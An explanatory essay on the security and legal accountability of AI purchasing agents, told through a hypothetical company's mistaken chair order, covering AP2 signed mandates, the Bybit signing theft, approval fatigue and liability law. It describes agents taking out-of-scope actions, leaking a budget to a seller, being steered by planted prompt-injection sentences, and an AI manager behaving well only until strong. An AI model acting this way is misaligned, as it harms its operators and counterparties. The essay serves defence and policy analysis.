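An agent can also understand its instructions, face no attacker, and still pursue something its operator did not ask for. Suppose Marlow tells the agent to keep office supplies available within budget. The agent might spend up to the limit every week so that no storeroom shelf is ever empty, when Marlow only wanted to avoid running out of supplies the office uses.

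Milder versions of this seem fairly common. Rashidi reports that in one study, coding agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's survey addressed the problem. This is understandable, because access control deals with what an agent may do, and these actions were allowed but not requested.

Reading the model's written reasoning could help explain an order, for example if it includes "the shelf must never be empty". But the same system produces that reasoning and may leave out whatever led to the order. A seller is also unlikely to see it.

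### Permitted actions that do harm in combination

Suppose the agent is allowed to read Marlow's internal budget and to email suppliers about prices. It reads that Marlow will pay up to 5,000 euros for chairs, then asks a seller whether 5,000 euros would be enough. The seller, who had been about to offer 4,000, quotes 4,990. Marlow allowed both actions, the agent meant well, and each signed message means exactly what it appears to mean.

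Marlow could forbid emailing suppliers after reading a budget, but somebody has to think of that rule in advance. An agent with 50 kinds of permitted action has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, even ignoring order. Most are harmless, which makes the dangerous ones easy to overlook. The seller cannot help either, because it receives an ordinary question about prices and cannot know what the agent read before sending it.

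### People who sign what they did not mean

People have the same problem with digital signatures, which Landrock and Pedersen discussed in 1998 in *WYSIWYS?* ("what you see is what you sign"). A person cannot read the bits that a computer signs, so they rely on what a program displays. If that program is faulty or malicious, they may approve one thing and sign another.

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit this way. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from several authorised people. The attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet. They altered the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transactions. The page showed a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but the transaction the staff signed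 replaced the code controlling the wallet, and the attackers then emptied it.

The right people signed on their own devices, and each signature was valid, so nobody had to steal a signing key. Requiring several people to approve the transaction did not help because they all relied on the same altered page. A separate device that displayed the transaction's real effect in plain language might have stopped the theft.

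The signers at Bybit had a specific intention, and investigators could compare it with what they signed. Marlow may have no specific intention about chairs to compare with the order. It could create a basis for comparison by recording what it wants before the agent starts shopping.

### Signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is now developing it as a standard. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. The first version included an Intent Mandate, which the user signed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, it could hold limits such as a product category, a budget and an expiry time. Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate, one for what the agent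 buys and one for how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable products, quantities and sellers; the agent's public key | The user, or the company providing the agent | The seller |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on price, total budget, payee and payment method; the agent's public key | The user, or the company providing the agent | The wallet provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
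| Closed Checkout Mandate | The final cart, as signed by the seller, and its fingerprint | The user or agent provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The seller |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Amount, payee, payment method and the same fingerprint | The user or agent provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The wallet provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

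If the employee wants 50 boxes of paper and does not want to supervise the purchase, the process described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* would run as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They might allow either of two brands of paper, exactly 50 boxes, three named sellers and at most 1,500 euros.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the employee. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
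3. The agent fills a cart, and the seller sends back a signed description of it.
4. The agent puts a fingerprint of that description in both closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The wallet provider compares the payment with the employee's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The seller checks that the fingerprint matches the cart it offered and that the cart meets the limits on products and sellers. It then requests payment.

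If a planted sentence leads the agent to put 40 chairs in the cart instead, the order fails at step 5 because 4,800 euros exceeds the 1,500-euro limit. An order for 12 chairs at 1,440 euros would pass step 5 but fail at step 6 because chairs are not on the list. These checks work even if nobody detects the planted sentence. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so the limits are meant to keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

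However, the seller checks the products, and in this example the seller may have planted the sentence. A dishonest seller could skip the check and request payment anyway. The wallet provider would not catch this, because it sees only the payment mandates and could not tell that the order was for 12 chairs instead of paper. Marlow would have to point out the mismatch in a dispute. It would have good evidence, since AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires whoever reviews the dispute to repeat the seller's checks.

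The agent also drafts the mandates, and the specification does not define how the agent works out what the user wants. If an attacker has already misled the agent, the draft may allow "office goods up to 5,000 euros" by listing every product in the catalogue. The employee is then the only safeguard, and she has to trust that each product's ID matches its title. The published rule compares only the IDs, so she could approve a line that says "paper" next to the ID for a chair.

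The employee's approval may not carry her signature either. AP2 lets the company providing the agent sign on the user's behalf, if the services checking the mandates trust that company. In a dispute, the mandate would show that the provider claimed the employee had approved it. AP2's documentation describes mandates as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", which seems too strong in this case. Even when the employee signs with her own key, the mandate proves only that she approved its terms.

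### Tests of the protocol

An empty list of limits satisfies every check because there is nothing to violate. Louck and colleagues found that the AP2 sample agent they tested, which handles purchases with the user present, creates mandates with no limits. The sample agent for unsupervised purchases sets a price range and a list of permitted payees, but they have not yet tested it against the attack that promotes a more expensive product. Their success rates also count what the agent looked up, put in the cart or recommended, and do not measure how often a person would have noticed the problem on the approval screen.

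In an earlier test, Debi and colleagues (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) got an agent using the first version of AP2 to change its product rankings and reveal another user's data. The test covered only ten trials of one shopping task on one model, but it identified the weakness that the later work measured: the mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses across all of version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them as high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. The ratings measure severity and do not predict how often attacks will happen. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built a testbed and demonstrated attacks on it covering all eight threats. They conclude that a validly signed transaction may not reflect what the user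 wanted if somebody had manipulated the information the agent used. They also list faithful display by the trusted surface as a security requirement that a deployment can fail to meet, and this is the requirement that failed at Bybit.

Louck and colleagues propose several fixes, which work best where software has something exact to compare. To protect payment details, the wallet would identify the user from the login session instead of accepting an email address from the agent. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the agent could no longer name somebody else's account. To protect the cart, software would record each product and price when the seller displays it, and reject any cart that does not match. In the researchers' own tests, these two checks blocked the attacks on payment details and carts without rejecting legitimate purchases.

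They could not block the attack that promotes a more expensive product, because the cart matches the listing exactly. They suggest that the agent ask the user before choosing the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has set a budget. Marlow has set a limit of 5,000 euros, so if the seller falsely says that its 90-euro chair has been discontinued, the agent can order 40 of the 120-euro chairs for 4,800 euros without asking anyone. Marlow then pays 1,200 euros more than it needed to.

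The researchers also tried using language software to compare the meaning of the request with the contents of the cart. This worked poorly when the user had asked for a type of product. "Running shoes" does not closely resemble the name of any particular shoe, so a filter strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many legitimate carts. The researchers therefore use this comparison only as a secondary signal.

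Payment companies now promote proof of intent by name. In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026) introduces it for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* by asking how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what its user asked "and nothing more".

According to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*, the system creates a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, and Mastercard intends it to work with AP2 and other protocols. Such a record would help settle a dispute over whether Marlow had authorised chairs, but it would not show that the agent chose the right ones. Louck and colleagues classify it as evidence for use after a purchase, not as a way to prevent one.

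### Asking a person to approve each order

Marlow could instead make an employee approve every order over 1,000 euros, which can catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule against. This would probably have stopped the chair order, since the employee would have seen "40 office chairs, 4,800 euros" and remembered asking for paper.

Requiring approval for every request does not scale well, however. At Marlow, an agent making two requests per second would keep 20 people busy, even if each decision took only 10 seconds. Almost all the requests would be fine, so the employees would learn that the answer is nearly always yes. They would then probably start clicking "allow" by reflex, as NIST warns.

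Browser warnings provide some of the best large-scale evidence. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a website's certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. So people do not ignore every warning, and a warning's design and frequency probably both matter. These figures are old and concern websites, so they are only a rough guide to how Marlow's staff would treat an agent's requests.

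Evidence about agents is thinner. A review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, described by Rashidi, found that people often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Many will presumably choose unrestricted access after a few days of interruptions.

The request for approval also has to come before the action. Rashidi reports that older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic has since fixed this.

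Even a careful employee can only judge what she sees. If the agent falsely reports that the 90-euro chair is no longer available, she may approve the 120-euro chair after reading every line. The order details on her screen would be accurate, but the reason for the order would be false. To catch this, she would have to check the seller's stock herself, and then the agent would not be saving her much work.

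Marlow would therefore do better to ask for approval rarely, for example when an order is large, is placed with a new seller or includes a product Marlow has never bought. The request should show what is unusual about the order. An attacker could still keep each order just below the size that triggers a request, so the spending limits remain necessary.

### Whether the inference is a category error

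Otsuka and colleagues call it a "category error" to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. They imagine an agent that an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection. A secure enclave runs the agent faithfully, because its code has not changed. A cryptographic proof correctly shows that the agent had permission to read a database. The agent then copies sensitive data out of the database, and every check succeeds because none tests why the agent acted.

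Two methods go beyond checking the signature. A behavioural contract attaches rules to an agent's identity and stops the agent if it breaks them, but an agent pursuing the wrong goal could follow every rule. The other method derives a signal from a model's internal calculations to show that a particular model produced a particular output. This could detect that somebody had substituted a different model, but not that a planted sentence had misled the right model.

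Their claim is correct about an ordinary signature on an order. Verify(pk, m, s) does not depend on what Marlow wanted, and no improvement in the mathematics would change that. But when there is also a mandate, software can check whether the order is in A, the set of orders the mandate allows. The orders that cause trouble are those in A but not in W, the set of orders Marlow wants.

If the mandate says "50 boxes of either of these two papers, from these three sellers, for at most 1,500 euros", A is small and nearly all of it is probably in W. If the mandate says only "up to 5,000 euros per order", A includes almost anything, even fish tanks. So precise terms can make a successful check fairly good evidence of what Marlow wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of a strict category error. Otsuka and colleagues' more modest claim, that valid credentials are necessary but not sufficient,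 fits mandates better.

But a narrow mandate also blocks orders that Marlow would have welcomed, such as a third brand of paper at half the price. Some wishes are also hard to state precisely. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if somebody first lists the acceptable seats, and the user delegated the task partly to avoid making that list.

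W can also change after Marlow signs. If a colleague buys paper on Tuesday morning, the agent's order that afternoon still matches the mandate, but Marlow no longer needs the paper. A short expiry time reduces this risk, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task.

Whether Marlow chose to allow an order may matter more for accountability than whether Marlow wanted it. If Marlow signed a mandate for "anything up to 5,000 euros" when it could easily have listed the products it needed, the mandate is good evidence that Marlow could have prevented the purchase of 40 chairs.

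## Who answers in law for a signed action

Marlow wants to return the 40 chairs, and the seller wants its 4,800 euros. A court would first ask whose act the order was (attribution), then who bears the loss (liability). If the seller planted the instruction that led Marlow's agent to order the chairs, the order may be Marlow's act, but Marlow may still owe nothing. If a thief signed the order with Marlow's key, it was the thief's act, but Marlow may have to pay for failing to protect the key.

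A seller cheated in a deal with Marlow's software can sue only a person or a company, because the software has no legal standing and owns nothing.

### Whose act the order was

In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 9, an electronic signature belongs to a person "if it was the act of the person". The seller can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure is reliable. In an example from the Act's official comments that is very close to Marlow's case, a company programs its computer to order goods in response to stock data, and the computer issues a purchase order in the company's name. The order is the company's act, just as if an employee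 had typed it.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. States have copied this rule into their codes, as in the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Marlow therefore can't escape the order just because nobody there read it.

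A language model that decides what "restock the office" means has much more freedom than a program that reorders paper when stock runs low. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On that view, the order for chairs might not be a contract. But Marlow could then benefit from being vague, by keeping the orders it liked and disowning the rest. The seller cannot see the instructions, so a court that asks what Marlow led the seller to believe would probably give more weight to the certificate and the spending limit than to the prompt.

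The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as those that follow fixed rules, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

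UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the text lists factors that may help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point to Marlow, even though a developer built the model and a cloud company may be running it. Article 7 therefore rules out the argument that the AI acted for itself. It does not cover whether a message came from Marlow's system, so a dispute about a stolen key needs other rules. UNCITRAL also considered a rule for working out what a person intended or knew when a machine acted for them, but left this to judges.

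European Union law pays more attention to who controls the key. The eIDAS regulation of 2014 reserves electronic signatures for human beings and gives companies electronic seals instead. An "advanced" signature requires a key that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. For an advanced seal, the company needs control but not sole control, which suits a key that software uses and several employees administer. If the certificate names Marlow, its agent's digital signature on an order is legally a seal, although seals and signatures use the same mathematics.

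A "qualified" signature or seal also requires a certificate from a supervised issuer and a certified device that protects the key. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. With a qualified seal, a court presumes that the data is intact and came from the named company. Courts can consider other seals as evidence, but without that presumption. The regulation leaves to other law how contracts are formed, so even a qualified seal shows only that Marlow issued the order. National contract law determines whether Marlow has to pay.

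### Errors and unexpected orders

Section 10 of UETA gives some relief for errors, but little of it helps Marlow. Under one rule, if both parties agreed to a security procedure and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of any change the other would have caught by doing the same. Suppose Marlow signed a fingerprint of an order for 40 chairs and a gateway changed the number to 400. A seller that had agreed to check the fingerprint but skipped the check could not hold Marlow to 400.

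Another rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. A customer might type 40 instead of 4 on a page with no confirmation screen. To be protected, the customer has to report the mistake promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably asks, and have gained nothing from them. Marlow can't use this rule because its software made the mistake. It would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which may help if the seller had reason to know something was wrong.

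Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law contains a similar test for automated systems, and countries may leave it out. The seller cannot rely on an order if both of these conditions hold:

1. Marlow could not reasonably have expected the order.
2. The seller knew, or should have known, that Marlow did not expect it.

This is an exception to UNCITRAL's starting principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. It covers programming errors and interference by third parties, which would presumably include prompt injection.

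A seller that planted the instruction would clearly meet the second condition. An honest seller whose page a stranger had altered probably would not, because an order for 40 office chairs looks ordinary. Marlow might also have trouble with the first condition. Prompt injection is well known, so a court could hold that a company whose agent reads strangers' web pages should expect some bad orders. It could instead hold that Marlow had no reason to expect this particular order. The second reading seems closer to the text, which concerns the action and not the general risk.

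Liability also depends on what the seller could check. If the order arrived with a signed mandate for 50 boxes of paper, the seller should have known that Marlow did not expect chairs. If the seller saw only a limit of 5,000 euros per order, it had no reason to question the order. A precise mandate is therefore useful even when the seller's software fails to enforce it, because Marlow can use it as evidence afterwards.

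### When a signature shifts the burden of proof

If Marlow claims that a thief signed the order and the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof will lose. Imagine 100 such disputes in which operators' own agents signed 60 of the orders and thieves signed 40, but nobody can tell which. If sellers must prove who signed, they lose all 100 cases, including the 60 over genuine orders. If operators must prove that their agents did not sign, they pay for all 100 orders, including the 40 that thieves signed.

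Cryptographers use "non-repudiation" to mean that a signer cannot deny a signature, but the law has traditionally allowed people to dispute even a signature that looks genuine, for example because somebody forged it or obtained it by fraud. In *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment*, McCullagh and Caelli (2000) argued that the technical meaning either removes this right or shifts the burden of proof from the recipient to the supposed signer. They thought the legal value of a digital signature should depend on how trustworthy the signing computer was.

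That same year, Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Risks of PKI*, identified non-repudiation as the main danger in the popular belief that online trade needed certificates. Online shops were already doing well without them, and credit-card rules protected the buyers. By contrast, Route Fifty's *The lowdown on PKI* (2005) reported that some existing and proposed laws made people with certified keys automatically liable for contracts that anyone validated with those keys. A person whose computer had a virus could owe money for something they had never seen. Utah's 1995 law, an early target of this criticism, is no longer in force.

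Today's rules vary. Under UETA, the seller still has to prove that the order was Marlow's act. A strong security procedure makes the seller's evidence more persuasive but creates no presumption, and Marlow can respond with evidence of forgery. A qualified seal under eIDAS creates a presumption that the order came from Marlow, which Marlow has to rebut. UNCITRAL's Article 8 does not allocate the burden of proof, but the commission's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) sometimes lets a recipient treat a message as the purported sender's even after someone proves that an unauthorised person sent it.

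EU payment law gives the customer much more protection. If a consumer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that the card or password worked is not necessarily enough to prove that they did. Businesses can agree to give up this protection, so Marlow may not have it.

Marlow could reasonably bear the burden of proof, since it chose where to keep the key and has the access logs, while the seller has only the signature. But a skilled thief may leave no trace. Microsoft never established how hackers obtained its signing key, and Marlow, a wholesaler, is unlikely to do better. One compromise would be to presume that Marlow signed every order placed before it reported a theft, but cap what it owes for those it credibly disputes. This would give Marlow a reason to report thefts quickly without making one stolen key ruinous.

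The parties could also settle the matter by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for this kind of trade, dated 28 May 2026 and not an official position of the European Law Institute. Standard terms could save small companies a lot of negotiation, but a large seller might still insist that Marlow accept responsibility for everything its key signs.

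The certificate's issuer might also be liable, for instance if it gave an impostor a certificate in Marlow's name. Ellison and Schneier (2000) wrote in *Ten Risks of PKI* that every issuer's policy document they had read disclaimed all liability. EU law has since become stricter. Under eIDAS, issuers are liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by breaching their duties. A court presumes that a qualified issuer was at fault unless the issuer proves otherwise, but a claimant must prove that any other issuer was at fault.

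### Marlow, the seller, the developer and the freight firm

The table applies these rules to several versions of the chair order. It assumes that nothing else makes the contract invalid and that the parties have not agreed otherwise.

| What went wrong | Whose act the order was | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The seller planted the instruction | Marlow's | The seller |
| An outsider planted it, and the seller did not know | Marlow's | Marlow, unless it can find the outsider |
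| The agent misread "restock the office" | Marlow's | Marlow |
| A thief signed with a copied key | The thief's | The seller or Marlow, depending on the burden of proof and how Marlow kept the key |

In the middle two cases, Marlow may want to recover its money from the model's developer. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves such claims to other law, so Marlow would start with the contract between them. Developers' standard terms typically cap their liability, and Marlow would have to show that the loss came from a fault in the model rather than from Marlow's own instructions. The seller would find it even harder to sue the developer, because the two have no contract and many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss between parties without one.

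The developer could still be liable, however. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2024 a federal court in California let them argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Neither decision established that Workday had discriminated against anyone, and this theory of liability depends on discrimination law, so it would not simply carry over to a dispute over office chairs.

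The 780-euro lorry involves a second operator, the freight firm, whose software made the booking on Marlow's behalf. UNCITRAL leaves that relationship to the ordinary law of agency, under which a principal generally must honour what its agent does within the authority it was given. The grant allowed bookings of up to 800 euros, so the haulier can bill Marlow. If the firm's software misread a clear description of the goods, Marlow can then try to recover the cost of refrigeration from the freight firm.

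If the lorry had cost 950 euros, the haulier would have had trouble charging Marlow. The haulier might not have had a good claim against the freight firm either, since it could see from the grant that the agent was exceeding its authority. A party that receives a request therefore takes a risk if it ignores a limit in the delegation chain.

Consumers who use a shopping company's agent are in a different position from Marlow, because the company is the operator and the consumer is the principal. A purchase would probably count in law as the consumer's, since the consumer asked for it and receives the goods. UETA's rule for individuals would not help if the agent bought the wrong thing, because it covers only mistakes people make themselves. The consumer would have to rely on consumer law, the card issuer's rules or the shopping company's own terms.

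### Fault-based and strict liability

Marlow generally has to pay for a valid order, no matter how careful the company was. Care matters more when an agent harms somebody outside the contract. Suppose Marlow's agent orders industrial cleaning fluid and tells the haulier it is harmless. The fluid leaks and does 100,000 euros of damage to another company's goods.

Under fault-based liability, that company has to show that Marlow failed to take a reasonable precaution against something it could have foreseen. A common way to think about this compares the cost of the precaution, B, with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If it would remove a probability p of a loss L, Marlow is careless when it skips a precaution for which:

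B < p × L

If the leak had a 1-in-500 chance of happening in a year, the expected harm was 200 euros a year. Marlow should then have an employee check orders for chemicals if the checks cost 50 euros a year, but not if they cost 5,000. Nobody knows this probability with much confidence for an agent that misdescribes goods only occasionally. A court would have to estimate it from Marlow's instructions, its testing and any earlier mistakes, and Marlow holds most of that evidence.

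Under strict liability, the company has to show that Marlow's agent caused the damage, but not that Marlow could have foreseen it. If the false description carries a valid signature from Marlow's agent, the company has most of the proof it needs, whereas in a fault-based claim the signature would only show whom to sue. Marlow would still buy the 50-euro check, since it saves 200 euros on average. It might also keep the agent away from chemicals if even careful use was not worth the risk. But Marlow would also pay for accidents it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, which may discourage companies from using agents that do more good than harm.

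The EU already applies strict liability to defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume parts of the case when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

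But the directive would not help with any of Marlow's disputes. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Someone burned by the cleaning fluid could claim if a defect in the agent's software caused the injury. The company whose goods the fluid ruined could not, nor could a furniture seller with an unpaid invoice. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against careless operators therefore depend mainly on national law.

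Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was to blame, so liability is not strict. Similarly, under UNCITRAL's Article 10, a party that breaks some other legal rule cannot excuse itself merely by saying that it used an automated system.

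### Operators without enough money

All these rules assume that the operator can pay, but a shell company may have almost nothing in the bank. Let H be the harm, q the chance that a victim can identify the operator, and A the operator's assets. If the victim wins every case against an operator it identifies, the expected payment is:

q × min(H, A)

Suppose the harm is 100,000 euros, the chance of identifying the operator is 0.9 and the operator has only 10,000 euros. The expected payment is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 euros. A perfect signing scheme would raise that chance to 1 but add only 1,000 euros to the expected payment. If the operator had assets or insurance to cover the full harm, the expected payment would be 90,000 euros even without better identification. Perfect identification would then add another 10,000 euros, so better signatures are more valuable when the operator can pay for the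 harm.

An operator with few assets also has less reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs 2,000 euros a year and lowers the annual chance of the harm from 20% to 10%. It prevents 10,000 euros of expected harm but saves the operator only 0.1 × 9,000 = 900 euros, so a selfish operator will not buy it. An operator with 100,000 euros to lose would save 9,000 euros and buy it.

Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would get the victim paid, but it could make the operator even less careful. If every operator pays the same premium, the precaution saves this operator nothing, compared with 900 euros without insurance. Making the operator pay the first 5,000 euros of each claim raises the saving to only 450 euros. The incentive returns if the insurer can check for the precaution and reduces the premium accordingly. A fully informed insurer could offer a discount of up to 9,000 euros,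 the amount it expects to save on claims.

An insurer has more reason than a furniture seller to examine a signing service's rules or read an attestation, because its check would cover a year's business rather than one order. But insurers have little experience of losses from agents, and a flaw in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud, which is what a shell company is most likely to commit. The law would have to make insurers pay victims anyway and then try to recover the money from the fraudster.

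A deposit avoids the problem of careless policyholders because the operator loses its own money. With 100,000 euros deposited, the precaution again saves 9,000 euros. But if the operator could have earned 6% on that money elsewhere, the deposit costs it 6,000 euros a year, and many small honest companies could not raise the sum. A deposit of 20,000 euros, equal to Marlow's weekly spending limit, would be more affordable and might cover unpaid orders. It would not cover the cleaning fluid, since the damage an agent can do depends little on how much it may spend.

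Somebody also has to track the claims on a deposit. If Marlow's agent left five sellers with unpaid orders of 4,800 euros each, they would be owed 24,000 euros in total, and each might have believed that the same 20,000-euro deposit protected it. A certificate could state how much cover an operator has, provided the issuer revoked it when the policy lapsed or the deposit ran out.

### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

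Arbel and colleagues would go further and hold AI systems themselves legally responsible for their actions. They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action by an AI system to a responsible human, which is roughly what signing keys are for. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that misbehaved.

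They give practical reasons why human liability is not enough. The human may be abroad, dead, impossible to find or unable to pay. Their deeper reason concerns control. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, because the employee knew the plan and could easily have chosen not to carry it out. An AI agent's goals come from its training, its instructions and its surroundings, and even a careful operator cannot predict all its decisions. Watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

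But penalties have to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy so long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to everything and hand her money to Betty. Copies of an AI system could do the same, and nobody can look inside them to see which goals they share.

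Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. The human owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. A public registry lists its number and public keys.
2. An AI manager receives the master key. It can use the key to spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
3. The manager issues limited tokens to other AI systems, for example to make purchases of up to $100. Other parties check these tokens against the registry.
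4. The law treats every action with a valid credential as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot argue that one of its AI systems exceeded its authority.
5. Victims sue the A-corp, and any damages come out of its property.

An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Arbel and colleagues expect the manager to avoid lawsuits and to share the A-corp's powers only with systems it trusts. A manager that chose badly would eventually run out of money, so the A-corps that survived would tend to have coherent goals. The law would work without anyone knowing how many AI systems were inside an A-corp or whether any of them was conscious. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

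Other scholars disagree about whether the law should treat AI systems as actors at all. According to Arbel and colleagues, Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that such businesses would mostly be useful for crime and could move to the least-regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to large markets and computing power. They also cite Desai and Riedl, who would keep responsibility with humans and companies because technology and commercial practice already restrain agents. Maarten Herbosch considers agents too limited and too dependent on people to need legal personality. Arbel and colleagues find this argument already dated, since agents can handle increasingly long tasks.

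Limited liability is a more immediate problem. Suppose Marlow has 2 million euros in assets and runs its agent directly. Using the earlier figures, the victim of a 100,000-euro accident can expect to recover 90,000 euros. If Marlow moves the agent into an A-corp with 10,000 euros, the expected payment falls to 9,000. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already reach owners who give a company too little money, mix its funds with their own or use it to hide fraud. Owners would also remain liable for wrongdoing they ordered, and Arbel and colleagues are willing to drop limited liability if it works badly. But to reach the owners, a victim would have to win an additional argument in court, whereas today the victim could sue Marlow directly.

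They expect businesses to avoid A-corps that seem unable to pay, but concede that a pedestrian cannot choose which AI-driven vehicle hits them. They use this as an argument for compulsory registration, but registration would only tell the pedestrian which A-corp to sue, so it would need to come with insurance or minimum capital. They also concede that an owner could take out all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it, which would leave the AI manager with less to lose.

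The deterrent also works only on a system whose goals depend on the A-corp's future. A purchasing agent whose only goal is to restock the office this week may have no use for money next month. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This suggests that models can respond to incentives they are given, but it is much weaker evidence that a group of models would organise itself into a unit with stable goals.

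The rule that a valid credential settles who is responsible also seems harsh. It resembles the old laws that made people answer for anything their certified key signed. If a thief copied the master key, or a planted sentence misled the AI manager, the A-corp would apparently have no defence. Giving the manager the master key also gives the most powerful credential to the component that is easiest to mislead. A signing service outside the model, with limits the manager could not change, would reduce that risk but would also make the A-corp less autonomous than its designers intend.

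Finally, an A-corp might give money and power to an AI system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that the law can more easily see and confiscate property held in a registered company. Their reply is plausible as long as most of the system's property stays in the company.

For the chair order, Marlow and the seller do not need an A-corp, because the seller already knows whom to bill and Marlow can afford to pay. An A-corp is more useful when an agent runs for years with little supervision, or when its owner could not reasonably have prevented a particular harm. In those cases, making the owner pay compensates the victim but may do little to change how the agent behaves.

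## Agents that do not sign, or sign as someone else

A furniture seller knows to bill Marlow because Marlow's agent signs its orders. Another operator's agent could fill in the same order form through an ordinary browser, without a signature and under a false name. The seller would then have nobody to sue unless it could find the operator some other way.

### How many agents sign

Nobody appears to have published the share of agent requests that are signed. The closest substitutes are surveys of how companies identify their agents. Otsuka and colleagues took their figures for separate agent identities (21.9% of organisations) and shared API keys (45.6%) from a 2026 report by Gravitee. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies believe they manage agents badly.

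Gravitee (2026) announced the report with results from 750 technology executives. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* adds that a polling company questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK in December 2025, all at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees. The same people may not have supplied the two figures in Otsuka and colleagues' paper. The announcement also states that 47% of 3 million agents, or more than 1.5 million, are neither monitored nor secured, but 47% of 3 million is 1.41 million.

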